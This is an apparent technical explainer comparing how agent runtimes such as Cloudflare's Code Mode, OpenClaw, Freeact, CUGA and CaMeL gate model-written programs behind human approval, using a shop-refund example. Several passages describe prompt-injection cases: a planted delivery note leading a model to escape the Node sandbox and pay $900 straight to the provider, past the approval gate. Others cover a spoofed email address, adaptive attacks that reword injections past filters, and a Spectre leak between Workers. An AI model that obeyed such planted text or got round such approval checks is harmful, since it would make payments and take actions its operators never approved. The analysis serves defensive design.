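A day is much longer than the roughly four minutes Anthropic's feature allows, but it may not cover a weekend. If the refund program pauses on Friday evening and the shop runs its maintenance every hour, the $900 request will be gone by Saturday night. Only the first six customers will have their refunds, leaving the last five without theirs. The shop should choose a longer limit if its manager doesn't work weekends.

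Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* recommends a different mechanism, the company's Workflows service, for applications that may have to hold a task for months or years. The developer writes the steps and the waiting point in advance, so Workflows suits a fixed expense process better than a program that a model has just written. The same page shows how to save who made each decision, when and why. The Code Mode log has no fields for these, and because expired runs also become `rejected`, a reader can't tell from the status alone whether a manager refused the refund or was away.

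By default, the runtime keeps the records of 50 finished runs. When a new run begins, the runtime adds its record and then deletes older ones, so the total can briefly reach 51 when that run finishes. It never automatically deletes the record of a run that is still running or paused.

A shop whose agent starts 60 programs a day would lose some refund records within a day, and it could no longer roll those runs back because rollback uses the log. The developer can raise the limit or copy the records elsewhere, which an audit trail for payments would require anyway.

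### Network requests outside the log

Replay protects only the calls that the runtime records, which is another reason to leave the sandbox's network blocked. The default value of the `globalOutbound` setting, `null`, blocks the network. A developer can instead supply a function that handles every outgoing request.

According to the comments in the Think package, setting this option to `undefined` gives the sandbox the same network access as the program that created it. JavaScript also returns `undefined` for a missing or misspelled setting, so anyone who fills in this option from a configuration file should check that the value is `null`.

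If the network is open, replay can also repeat an unapproved payment. A request that the refund program sends straight to the payment provider at its start would go out on all 13 passes, because the runtime has no record of it and can't return a stored result.

Wrapping the request in `codemode.step()` prevents the repetition, and Cloudflare recommends this for direct network operations that must not happen twice. But payments belong in a connector, because the step doesn't ask anyone for approval, so one unapproved payment would still go through instead of 13.

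### What has been tested

Nearly everything known about this runtime comes from Cloudflare's documentation, which describes how it should behave. No independent test of its approvals, replay or rollback seems to have been published. Cloudflare writes unusually frankly about failures, and many of the problems above follow directly from its documented rules. That makes the design easier to assess, but it doesn't show that the software follows those rules when a host crashes, two approvals arrive together or a program deliberately tries to interfere with the log.

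eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes an attack on the isolation underneath Code Mode. One Worker read an access token from another on Cloudflare's production network, at up to 12 bits per second. Spectre attacks exploit the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, which leaves measurable traces of private data. This one worked because Workers belonging to different customers can share a process on the same machine. It needed no flaw in the JavaScript engine and no ordinary escape from the sandbox.

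The researchers controlled both Workers and had planted the token themselves. Cloudflare said it had mitigated the technique and reported no signs that anyone had used it in a real attack.

This matters for Code Mode because its default executor also runs generated code in a Worker. A program that read the payment provider's key could try to send it out through `email`, even with the network blocked. The researchers didn't attack Code Mode, so their result concerns the sandbox and doesn't show whether the approval gate works as documented.

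## OpenClaw and Freeact: holding a running program while a call is approved

A program can stay in memory while one of its calls waits for approval. When the refund program reaches `await tools.refund(...)`, it waits for an answer, whether the delay comes from a slow payment provider or from a manager who hasn't decided yet. The host can therefore leave the program paused partway through its loop and answer the call once the manager has decided.

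Two open-source projects hold a running program while a tool call awaits approval. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines and usually talk to through chat apps. Freeact, from Gradion AI, is an agent library that developers build into their own Python applications.

### From the program to the Gateway

OpenClaw's host is the Gateway, a long-running process that owns the agent's sessions, permissions and tools. Code Mode removes most of those tools from the model's tool list and puts them in a catalog that programs can search and call. OpenClaw's *Code Mode tool surface* lists the tools that remain: `exec`, which runs a JavaScript program; `wait`, which resumes an unfinished one; `message`; and a few tools that only work as direct calls.

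The model passes `exec` the code and a short title, such as "Refund late orders". When the program calls `refund`, the request crosses the bridge, and the Gateway handles it much as it would a direct call. According to OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals*, the call keeps its session, sender and chat channel, and the approval policy and any hooks that plugins run before a tool call still apply.

A hook would be a natural place for the shop's $100 rule, because it receives the actual amount. Hooks also receive the outer call, labeled `code_mode_exec`. The label lets a rule for shell commands exclude JavaScript programs, which it could otherwise confuse with shell commands because OpenClaw's ordinary shell tool is also named `exec`.

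### Tools that a program cannot call

If the developer's policy denies a tool, the program gets no function for it and can't find it by searching the catalog. OpenClaw's *Code Mode maintainer notes* also call for a test that tries to reach denied tools by guessing their internal IDs.

The catalog also omits some permitted tools. For example, a tool that returns an image stays a direct tool because the bridge carries only JSON, a text format for structured data.

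The catalog also leaves out Code Mode's own `exec` and `wait`, so a program can't start another Code Mode run. If it could, it might generate and launch code that the model never submitted in a direct call, and a hook that inspects the outer call would check only the first program. However, Swarm, a feature that is on by default, lets a program start other agents if the developer's policy allows the tool for that. A shop that wants its refund program only to issue refunds and send emails should turn Swarm off.

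### While the manager decides

By default, a program has 10 seconds for each `exec` or `wait` call, and a developer can raise this to 60. OpenClaw's *Code Mode configuration* explains that computation and ordinary tool calls count toward this limit, but waiting for approval doesn't. If the refund program spends four seconds on its first six orders, it still has six seconds left when the manager answers, even if the answer takes an hour. The `exec` call stays open during the wait, and the model doesn't need to take any action.

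OpenClaw gives the details only for "native-channel exec approvals", which appear to be requests to approve shell commands, sent to the operator's chat. The configuration page says more broadly that the clock pauses during approval waits, so a shop should check that this holds for its own refund tool. The maintainer notes say tests should cover approvals for calls made by programs, but their 16-step end-to-end plan has no step in which a person approves or refuses such a call.

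Slow tools do use up the time. If each of the refund program's 25 calls takes a second, the program is still running after 10 seconds, so `exec` returns the status `waiting` with a run ID. The model must then call `wait` twice to finish the job. If it doesn't, the program expires after 15 minutes by default, with only some customers refunded. The model can avoid this by setting `awaitResults: true`, which keeps the `exec` call open until the tools have finished.

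The same expiry applies when a program deliberately hands control back to the model while one of its calls is awaiting the manager's approval. OpenClaw keeps watching for the decision, but the paused program can expire before the manager answers.

### When a call fails

If the payment provider returns an error for the fourth refund, a program can catch the error and continue. The refund program has no code for that, so it stops before sending the fourth email, and the model receives a failed result containing the error.

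OpenClaw doesn't run the program again. Its *Code Mode quickstart* explains that earlier calls may already have changed something, so the model should check the current state and do only what remains. Here, the model should find that three customers already have their refunds and emails, then write a program for the others. Each call in the new program goes through the hooks and approvals again.

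The fourth refund may or may not have gone through. Errors include an `effectStatus` field, which remains `"unknown"` because a tool can reject its input after it has started work, or finish the work and then return a badly formatted result. For example, if the payment provider's receipt contains text where the tool's definition specifies a number, the program gets an error even though the refund went through.

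Other tools report failure in an ordinary return value, which the refund program would ignore, as it would with Anthropic's feature.

### Why the executor matters

OpenClaw lets a developer choose between two executors. The default, Node, uses the `vm` module of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript outside a browser. This module gives the code its own set of global variables, and OpenClaw blocks the usual ways of loading more modules. But the code runs in a thread of an ordinary Node.js process, and OpenClaw warns that neither the thread nor the module is a security boundary.

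A customer could hide instructions for the agent in an order's delivery note. The model might read the note in one program's output and follow the instructions in the next program it writes. That program could then break out of the `vm` context, find the payment provider's key in a file the process can read, and request a $900 refund directly from the provider.

In this case, the Gateway receives no `refund` call. The hook never receives the amount, the manager gets no request, and the history of program-made calls has no entry for the payment. The approval gate could work as designed and still not stop the payment. OpenClaw acknowledges that its tool checks "do not contain a Node VM escape".

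The other executor, QuickJS, is a small JavaScript engine that runs inside WebAssembly, much like the one in Deep Agents. Programs running in it have no built-in access to files, the network, other processes or environment variables. To pay the $900 without a tool call, the program would have to exploit a flaw in that isolation. If QuickJS fails to load, OpenClaw stops the run instead of falling back to Node.

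Running a program in QuickJS doesn't make powerful tools safe. If the policy lets programs use the shell, a program can use it to contact the payment provider, and any approval would then be for a shell command. A manager who would question a $900 refund might not recognise one inside a long command.

OpenClaw now runs model-written code in Node unless the user chooses another executor, which is hard to reconcile with its own advice that such code "must be treated as hostile". An earlier edition of its documentation listed QuickJS as the runtime. Users may also get Code Mode without choosing it. The internals page lists it as disabled by default, but the quickstart and configuration pages both describe it as on by default for models that write such programs well, including Claude Opus 5.5. A shop that lets OpenClaw send refunds should explicitly select QuickJS.

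### Freeact asks about the program and then about each call

Freeact requests approval for the Python program as a whole, and then for each tool call and shell command as the program reaches it, according to Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*. A Python version of the refund program would therefore produce 26 requests: one for the code, one for the list of orders, and 24 for the refunds and emails. Freeact can answer some of these automatically using stored permission rules.

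Each request arrives in the application as an `ApprovalRequest` event. A program-made call has the type `GenericCall` and a field named `ptc`, for "programmatic tool call", set to `True`. Freeact then suspends execution until the application calls `approve()`. The shop's code might look roughly like this:

```
async for event in agent.stream(task):
    match event:
        case ApprovalRequest(tool_call=GenericCall(ptc=True) as call) as request:
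            request.approve(await shop_allows(call))
        case ApprovalRequest() as request:
            request.approve(await manager_approves(request))
```

Here, `shop_allows` would automatically approve refunds of up to $100 and send larger ones to the manager for approval. The second case covers everything else, including the program's source code.

For shell commands, Freeact fills in any Python variables before it asks for approval, so the user sees the actual values. It also splits a command joined with `&&` into separate requests, so that a destructive command isn't approved as part of a harmless-looking one. It makes only one request for a longer script marked `%%bash`.

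Freeact always requests approval and leaves the decision to the application. Gradion AI's tutorial for developers approves every request. The example in Gradion AI's *freeact*, an earlier edition of the documentation, prints each tool's name and arguments and then calls `request.approve(True)`. An application built on that example would print the details of the $900 refund and immediately pay it. Gradion AI also supplies a permission manager with "allow" and "ask" rules. If a call matches both, the user gets a prompt, so a broad "allow" rule can't override a narrower "ask" rule.

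If the application calls `approve(False)`, Freeact rejects the call and ends the agent's turn. The final output has `approval_rejected` set to `True`, so the application can tell why the program stopped without interpreting the text. The loop never reaches the last five customers, as with a rejection in Cloudflare's runtime. If the shop wants the loop to continue past a refused order, the tool itself has to return a message that the refund is on hold.

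Freeact's approvals depend on isolation too. Gradion AI promotes using any Python package, including `httpx` for web requests. A program that contacts the payment provider through `httpx` makes no tool call and runs no shell command, so Freeact has nothing to intercept after the first approval. Whoever approved the source code may have noticed the request, but nobody will see the amount if the program calculates it later.

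A sandbox can block that request, but in the earlier edition Freeact's is off unless the developer turns it on. Once on, its default settings block internet access but let the program reach the local server that executes tools. The program can still read every file except those named `.env`, including any other file that holds a payment key.

### One pass instead of thirteen

If every refund needs approval, a held program makes the same 25 real calls as in Cloudflare's runtime, but in one pass instead of 13. With 1,200 late orders, it would make 2,401 calls, still in one pass.

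The program also doesn't have to be deterministic, so the model can write code that uses the current time or random numbers without wrapping them in a special function.

OpenClaw also allows parallel calls, with up to 16 in progress at once by default, so all twelve refunds could wait for approval together and the manager could see that they add up to $1,340. If a developer marks `refund` as sequential, each refund instead runs alone, with no other tool call in progress. If a program requests 1,200 refunds at once, it exceeds OpenClaw's queue limit of 128 waiting calls, and OpenClaw rejects the whole batch before sending any.

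A program's data can go out of date while the program is held, so the refund tool should check the order again before paying, as it should with replay.

Held programs also take up memory. By default, each Node program may use a heap of about 64 MiB, so the 64 programs that OpenClaw can hold at once could use about 4 GiB, plus overhead. QuickJS can save a suspended program as a snapshot of at most 10 MiB, so 64 snapshots would take up at most 640 MiB. A paused run in Cloudflare's runtime needs only a database record.

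The limit of 64 applies to the whole process. According to OpenClaw, a program reserves one of the 64 places before its first tool call and keeps it until the program finishes. If 64 programs were waiting for managers to approve calls, another program couldn't call any tools, even just to read the list of orders.

### If the process dies during the wait

OpenClaw keeps suspended programs, including QuickJS snapshots, only in the Gateway's memory. If the Gateway restarts while the $900 refund is waiting for approval, the program is lost. A later `wait` call fails, and OpenClaw warns that the earlier calls may still have taken effect.

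After a restart, OpenClaw can prompt the model to rerun a program with `restartSafe: true`, but only if every tool the program calls is safe to repeat. It rejects tools that aren't marked as safe, and a developer should never mark `refund` that way, so OpenClaw won't automatically refund the first six customers twice. The model could still write a new program that starts from the beginning, so here too the shop needs its own record of refunded orders.

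The program can't reliably keep that record itself. OpenClaw's `store` function keeps small values across restarts, but it saves them only when the program finishes successfully. A model might reasonably use it to note each completed refund, but if the Gateway stops during the seventh, all six notes are lost.

OpenClaw normally saves the completed refunds in the session history for people to read, but it doesn't add them to the conversation it sends to the model. The operator may therefore have to tell the model which customers have already been refunded.

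Gradion AI documents two ways a Freeact request can end without an answer. Freeact rejects the pending call if the application stops reading the agent's events. If the developer sets `approval_timeout`, Freeact also rejects any call that waits for approval longer than that limit. Rejection is a safe outcome for a payment, but Freeact must be running to reject the call.

Gradion AI doesn't describe what happens if the process crashes. In the earlier edition, a pending request is a Python object in memory, and stopping the agent also stops the Python session that runs its code, so a crash would probably lose both the request and the place where the program paused. Before using Freeact for refunds, a developer should kill the process while a request is waiting and check that the payment doesn't go out.

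With replay, a run waiting for approval in Cloudflare's runtime survives a restart. In OpenClaw, a restart before the manager answers can lose the program, and Freeact probably has the same weakness. That may be acceptable if the manager replies within minutes, but an overnight approval would work only if nobody restarted the machine before morning.

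## Approving the whole program before it runs

If a person approves a program before it runs, the host only has to store the source code while it waits. It has nothing to hold in memory or replay, so a restart overnight does no harm. If the manager refuses, no refunds have been issued yet. However, the manager has to decide before the program has read any orders.

### Scanning the code for tool names

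*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of policy that a developer can add to CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. One of them, Tool Approval, takes effect after the model has written its code. CUGA scans the code for tool calls, and if it finds a tool that a policy lists, it pauses for approval before running anything.

Marreed, Adi and colleagues, in *Introducing CUGA Policies*, show how to write such a policy. The shop's version might look like this:

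```
await agent.policies.add_tool_approval(
    name="Refund approval",
    required_tools=["refund"],
    approval_message="This program sends refunds. Check the code.",
    show_code_preview=True,
    auto_approve_after=None,
    priority=70,
)
```

CUGA would find `refund` in the program and show the manager the code. After approval, the program would run from start to finish. The paper describes no further check on the program's individual calls.

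The policy matches a tool's name, regardless of how the program uses it. Marreed and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send a summary to the team and gets code that would email 50,000 addresses. A policy on `send_bulk_email` would stop that program, but also one that emails five people. If the code loads the addresses from a database, the person reading it can't tell the two programs apart either.

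When several policies match, CUGA applies the one with the highest priority. CUGA's bulk email example sets `auto_approve_after` to 300, which lets the program run if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Suppose the shop has that setting on a policy for `email`, while its refund policy waits indefinitely. The refund program matches both. If the email policy has the higher priority, the refunds would apparently go out after five minutes without anyone's approval. Freeact is safer for payments because it rejects the call when its timeout expires.

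### What IBM's evaluation measured

Shlomov and colleagues compared CUGA with and without its policies on two benchmarks. OAK has 27 customer-care tasks in health insurance, such as processing claims and looking up coverage. BPO has 26 back-office tasks, many of them questions about recruitment data. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Tokens without policies | Tokens with policies |
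|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26.2k | 40k |
| OAK | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28.2k | 44k |
| OAK | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44k | 85k |
| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7M | 6.6M |
| BPO | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7M | 8.8M |
| BPO | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2M | 9.0M |

The gains are large, and so is the extra token use, which rose by at least 45% and more than tripled for GPT-4.1 on BPO. But there is no sign that approval contributed to them. The appendix lists five policies for BPO, and none of them is a Tool Approval. Four are Playbooks, which add instructions to the model's prompt, and one is a Tool Guide, which adds warnings to the descriptions of 19 unreliable tools. (The main text describes one of the Playbooks as an Intent Guard, a policy that blocks forbidden requests.)

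In a separate test on BPO with GPT-OSS-120B, two of these policies raised the success rate from 46.2% to 71.8%, and all five raised it to 78.2%, averaged over three runs. Most of the improvement came from telling the agent which questions its tools couldn't answer, which took five tasks from failing every run to passing every run. The appendix matches each policy to failures on the same 26 tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

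Tool Approval appears only in a demonstration, where the agent writes code to delete a database and CUGA pauses before running it. The paper has no figures on how often the scan misses a call or how well people judge the code they review.

### Asking about every program

Microsoft's Agent Framework skips the scan. According to Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) and the current documentation, if any tool available to programs requires approval, the framework asks for approval of the whole code block, even when the code never calls that tool. In Microsoft's .NET example, programs can use two harmless tools and `send_email`, which needs approval, so even a program that only looks up a document has to wait for approval.

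Microsoft's rule catches programs that a scan might miss, because it doesn't depend on what the code looks like. CUGA can let a program that only reads orders run without interruption, but if its scan overlooks a refund, the refund goes out without approval. Under Microsoft's rule, the manager has to approve every program and may stop reading them after enough harmless ones. Microsoft mentions approval prompts for individual tools inside the code as a possible addition.

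### What the manager can learn from the code

The code can reveal mistakes that no single request contains. A request to refund one customer $40 looks fine by itself. The program shows that the agent will refund every late order without checking whether a colleague has already done so, and will send each email without checking what `refund` returned. A reviewer who notices this can ask for a better program before it runs. But the reviewer has to be able to read code, and a shop manager may not know how.

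The manager also makes one decision instead of twelve. In Cloudflare's runtime and in Freeact, refusing the seventh refund leaves six customers refunded and five still waiting, whereas refusing the whole program before it runs means that no customer is refunded. The system in *Metis* (2026) similarly settles every pending decision in a batch of calls before it allows the first side effect.

A crash or a bug can still stop an approved program halfway. Stricter checks before the program runs can prevent some of these failures. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model writes Scala, a language in which every value has a type, and the compiler checks the code before any of it runs. If the refund program passed text where `refund` expects a number, the compiler would reject it before anyone received a refund.

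### What the code leaves open

The manager can see a loop in the code, but the number of refunds and their amounts depend on what `listOrders` returns. An automated reviewer, such as those in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can't find the $900 in the code either.

Analysis of the code can sometimes put limits on values it can't know. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains abstract interpretation, which runs a program on summaries instead of real values. A number becomes a range, for example, and a network address becomes a pattern. If E(p) is the set of effects that program p can have, the analysis computes a larger set Ê(p) that contains all of them:

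```
E(p) ⊆ Ê(p)
```

If everything in Ê(p) is permitted, the program can't do anything forbidden. The analysis may raise false alarms, because Ê(p) can include effects that the program could never have.

For the refund program, the result is no help: any number of refunds, each of any amount. It becomes useful if the model writes limits into the code:

```
for (const order of late.slice(0, 20)) {
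  if (order.refundDue <= 100) {
    await tools.refund({ orderId: order.id, amount: order.refundDue });
    await tools.email({ to: order.customer, template: "late-delivery" });
  }
}
```

This version can send at most 20 refunds of at most $100 each, so it can't pay out more than $2,000. It skips the $900 order.

The choice of tool can also depend on data. A model might write this line:

```
await tools[order.nextStep]({ orderId: order.id, amount: order.refundDue });
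```

If an order's `nextStep` field contains "refund", the program sends a refund, even though `refund(` never appears in the code. A scan for calls to `refund` would miss it.

Research on ordinary software shows that finding calls in source code is hard. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that works out which functions a Python program calls. About 99.2% of the calls it reported were correct, but it found only about 69.9% of the actual calls. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) reports a successor that finds at least 20% more.

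PyCG's figure probably overstates the risk for tool scans. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared PyCG's results with the calls that programs made while running. Of the functions PyCG missed, 59% belonged to Python's built-in types, like the one that strips spaces from text, and these can't take actions such as sending a refund. Nobody seems to have published a miss rate for the short programs that models write to call tools.

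### Showing the manager real values

The shop can put the real values in front of the manager by splitting the job in two. One program reads the orders and returns the late ones, and the model writes them into a second program:

```
const refunds = [
  { orderId: "A-1001", amount: 40 },
  // five more orders at 40
  { orderId: "A-1007", amount: 900 },
  // five more orders at 40
];
```

The manager can now see the $900, and the host can calculate the $1,340 total before the second program runs. But the model has to copy every order, which uses tokens and can lead to mistakes. With 1,200 orders, few managers would read the whole list.

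The host could also run the program but hold back its effects. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which the system can undo, from external effects such as messages, which it can hold until a decision is made to release them. The refund program could finish with all twelve refunds and emails waiting, so the manager would see every amount at once. This works only if the program can continue without a real answer from the payment provider.

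*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that runs a database command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. The system checks whether the type of operation, the table and the number of writes match what was approved. In the paper's example, an approved change to an invoice also creates a notification that wasn't approved, so the system undoes both. This check could catch a thirteenth refund record if twelve were approved, but not a refund of $900 in place of $40, because it doesn't compare amounts. The system also can't undo a payment that the shop has already sent.

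### Approving the plan together with its limits

A manager who doesn't know the amounts can still decide which amounts are acceptable. The approval would cover the program and a set of limits, and the host would check every call against them. For the refund program, the approval might include:

```
program      this exact source code
tools        listOrders, refund, email
recipients   the customer recorded on each late order
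refunds      at most 15, one per order, up to $100 each
emails       at most 15, only after a completed refund
total        at most $600
expires      two hours after approval
```

The first six refunds pass. The seventh exceeds the $100 limit, so the host holds it for the manager or refuses it. If the program can continue past a refusal, it refunds the other five customers and pays out $440 in total. The manager then reviews only the unusual refund instead of all twelve. A program can't get around the limits by choosing a tool indirectly, because the host checks the actual tool and arguments when the call arrives.

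The host should look up the recipient and the order's status in the shop's own records, because the program could supply incorrect values. The limit of one refund per order also stops the program from splitting the $900 into nine refunds of $100. Counting the total correctly is harder when several refunds run at once.

These limits can reintroduce the problem of half-finished runs, since the program may reach one after paying six customers. It reaches a limit when the data or its behaviour differs from what the manager agreed to, so the manager should be told.

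In *ToolFence* (2026), a model sets the limits by working out the minimum permissions for the user's request before the agent sees any outside content. Hidden instructions in a delivery note would arrive too late to influence the permissions. The system then checks each proposed call against them. The model might still choose badly, so the manager should see the limits alongside the code.

No published system seems to let a user approve a model-written program and then use that approval to limit each call the program makes. The closest test, in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), covers approval of single calls. The paper describes a gateway that can turn an approval into a grant for further calls. The arguments of those calls must match what the user approved, except in fields that the grant allows to vary within stated bounds. The grant also has an expiry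 time and a maximum number of uses.

Across 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, the gateway stopped attempts to change an approved call, reuse an approval or exceed a grant's limits. All the approvers were simulated people or language models, so the results don't show whether real managers would choose sensible limits.

Other projects provide parts of the combination. The runtime in *DADL* (2026) caps the number of API calls that a model-written program can make, though a person doesn't set the cap when approving the program. *Guarded Commits* (2026) stores each approval as a record, and the component that holds the credentials must check the pending action against that record before executing it. For a program, the record could include a fingerprint of the source code, so that code changed after approval would fail the check.

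The host must also keep its counts when a run pauses. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a test in which the count of tool calls carries over after a person pauses and then approves a run. In the shop, approving the $900 refund should not give the program another 15 refunds. *Agenra* (2026) combines call quotas with permits for exact calls, and includes a proof that each permit allows at most one call. A failed call still uses up its permit and counts toward the quota. This is safe for refunds, because a payment may have gone through despite the error.

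If the bad data field had contained $95 instead of $900, the refund would have passed every limit. To screen an amount like that, the host has to check where it came from. In *AgentCap* (2026), the gateway enforces a lifetime and a call budget for each approved action, and the system also rejects any argument supported only by untrusted content.

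## CaMeL: an interpreter that checks where each argument came from

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks the origin of every value and checks that origin before each tool call. An ordinary bridge passes the host only the value. When a program calls `refund` with an amount of 900, the request doesn't show whether the program read that number from the shop's billing records or from a note that a customer typed at checkout. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, proposed the design.

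CaMeL is meant to stop prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or a delivery note, so that the model follows them instead of the user's request.

### Two models and one interpreter

CaMeL builds on an idea from 2023. Its originator, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it divides the work between two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the furthest version of this idea, in which the model writes a complete program before anything reads the data. CaMeL works like this:

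1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. The interpreter breaks the program into its smallest parts and executes them one by one.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as an address in an email, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format.
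4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the arguments and their labels to a policy for that tool. If the policy can't allow the call, the user has to decide.

In OpenClaw, a hostile delivery note could influence the next program that the model wrote. CaMeL's privileged model never reads the note.

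This protects which calls run, in what order and under what conditions, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call control flow in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. It doesn't protect data flow, meaning the values that end up in the arguments, so an attacker who can't add a payment to the program may still be able to change who receives one. The labels and policies are there to prevent this.

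A value computed from two others inherits from both. If z comes from x and y, the rules are:

```
sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the second rule to lists of permitted readers. In the shop, the manager and the accountant might be allowed to read a fraud report, while the manager, the accountant and the customer can all read the order. Only the manager and the accountant could read a summary of both. A policy on `email` could stop the program from sending the summary to the customer.

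CaMeL needs its own interpreter to track the labels. A standard JavaScript or Python engine would add two numbers without recording where they came from.

### Checking the recipient of an email

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model might write:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", message, returns=EmailAddress)
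send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="See you there.")
```

Suppose the policy lets an email go out only if the recipient's address came from the user or from the company's contact list:

```
def may_send(to):
    if to.sources <= {"user request", "company contacts"}:
        return ALLOW
    return ASK_USER
```

The `<=` checks that every source of the address is on the list. If the user had typed Bob's address in the request, it would appear in the program as fixed text. Its only source would be the user, and the email would go out without asking the user first. An address looked up in the company's contacts would pass too.

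Here, though, the address came from an email, which anyone could have sent. An attacker might have written, "Bob now uses bob@attacker.example". The quarantined model would probably return that address, which would pass the format check because it is a valid email address. The program would still have the same three steps. But the inbox is among the sources of `address`, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything.

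The user gets the same question even if the email is legitimate and the address really is Bob's. The user has to know or find out Bob's address to give a useful answer.

### Why the $900 refund passes

The refund program suits CaMeL well. The model writes it from the manager's request alone, and the program reads named fields such as `order.refundDue`, so it doesn't need the quarantined model. If the shop labels the amounts as coming from its billing records and the delivery notes as coming from customers, a sensible policy would allow a refund whose amount came only from billing.

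All twelve amounts pass. The $900 and the eleven amounts of $40 are all in the billing records and have the same label. The interpreter has correctly identified where the $900 came from, but the amount is wrong.

A stricter label doesn't help. If the shop marked every order record as untrusted, the interpreter would ask the manager to approve all twelve refunds, and the bad one would again look like the rest.

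The labels would let the policy stop some mistaken refunds that are under the $100 limit. If a customer wrote "refund due: $95" in a delivery note and the program took the amount from there, the policy would block the refund. It would still allow the refund if the same $95 came from a faulty billing field.

Kolluri and colleagues say that, in all designs that use such labels, the checks can replace a person's approval as a defence against attacks but don't catch a model's invented facts or its misreading of a task. If the privileged model failed to select the late orders and refunded everyone, every amount would still have the right origin, so the checks wouldn't catch the mistake. The checks also depend on the tools being trustworthy.

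Since a CaMeL policy receives the arguments as well as their labels, the shop can put both checks in one place:

```
def may_refund(order_id, amount):
    if not amount.sources <= {"billing records"}:
        return ASK_USER
    if amount.value > 100:
        return ASK_USER
    return ALLOW
```

The second condition stops the $900. It is the same $100 rule as before and would work without any labels.

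### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose development Debenedetti also led. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the chat service Slack and a travel agency. It also has 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Researchers plant instructions for one of these goals in the data the agent reads during a task. The current version has 949 combinations of task and attacker goal.

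The revised paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling. This is a large increase for a design based on programs, given that Anthropic's programs save tokens.

Results for a single model can be much lower. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) repeat CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, because they couldn't fully reproduce them. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) report their own runs of CaMeL. *SecureClaw* adapted the released code and used 629 attacks, while *Kairos* ran CaMeL with its policies switched on.

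| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 57.7% | 50.0% | 83.0% |
| CaMeL, published figures for GPT-4o | 0% | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL in *SecureClaw* | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| CaMeL in *Kairos*, first model | 0.2% | 40.7% | 38.0% |
| CaMeL in *Kairos*, second model | 0.4% | 37.0% | 40.4% |

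CaMeL stopped all or nearly all of the attacks every time. Attacks also made little difference to how much work it completed, whereas they cut the undefended agent's completion rate from 83% to 50%.

How much work CaMeL completes is much less certain. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with "comparable task performance", but in the reruns it finished only 30 to 40% of the tasks. Both reruns come from papers that propose rival defences, so their authors had less reason to tune CaMeL than its inventors did.

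Some of the difference may come from how well the tools are documented. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before the tool has returned one, so it needs the exact format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add full descriptions of the results to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well, as the original evaluation had done. The refund program, for example, would fail if the model's code used the wrong field name, such as `refund_amount`.

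### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, so a filter can score well by recognising it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that has a model clean each tool result before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o, the filter stopped every attack and the agent completed 74.1% of the tasks, far more than CaMeL did. They argued that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, rather than concluding that filters had solved the problem.

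*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that learns from its attempts. A separate model rewrites the hidden instruction up to six times, using only feedback on whether each version worked. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, the PIGuard filter went from stopping every attack to letting 28% through. Across ten defences and five models, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

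Rewording an attack can help it get past a filter that checks the text, but it doesn't change CaMeL's label, which depends on where the text came from. Ma and colleagues add that this protection requires correctly written policies.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the choice look less clear. On a set of newly generated attacks, 17.5% succeeded without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor, another filter that uses a model, and 2.5% with CaMeL. However, PromptArmor completed 90% of the tasks and CaMeL only 27.5%. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so the set may contain only about 40 cases.

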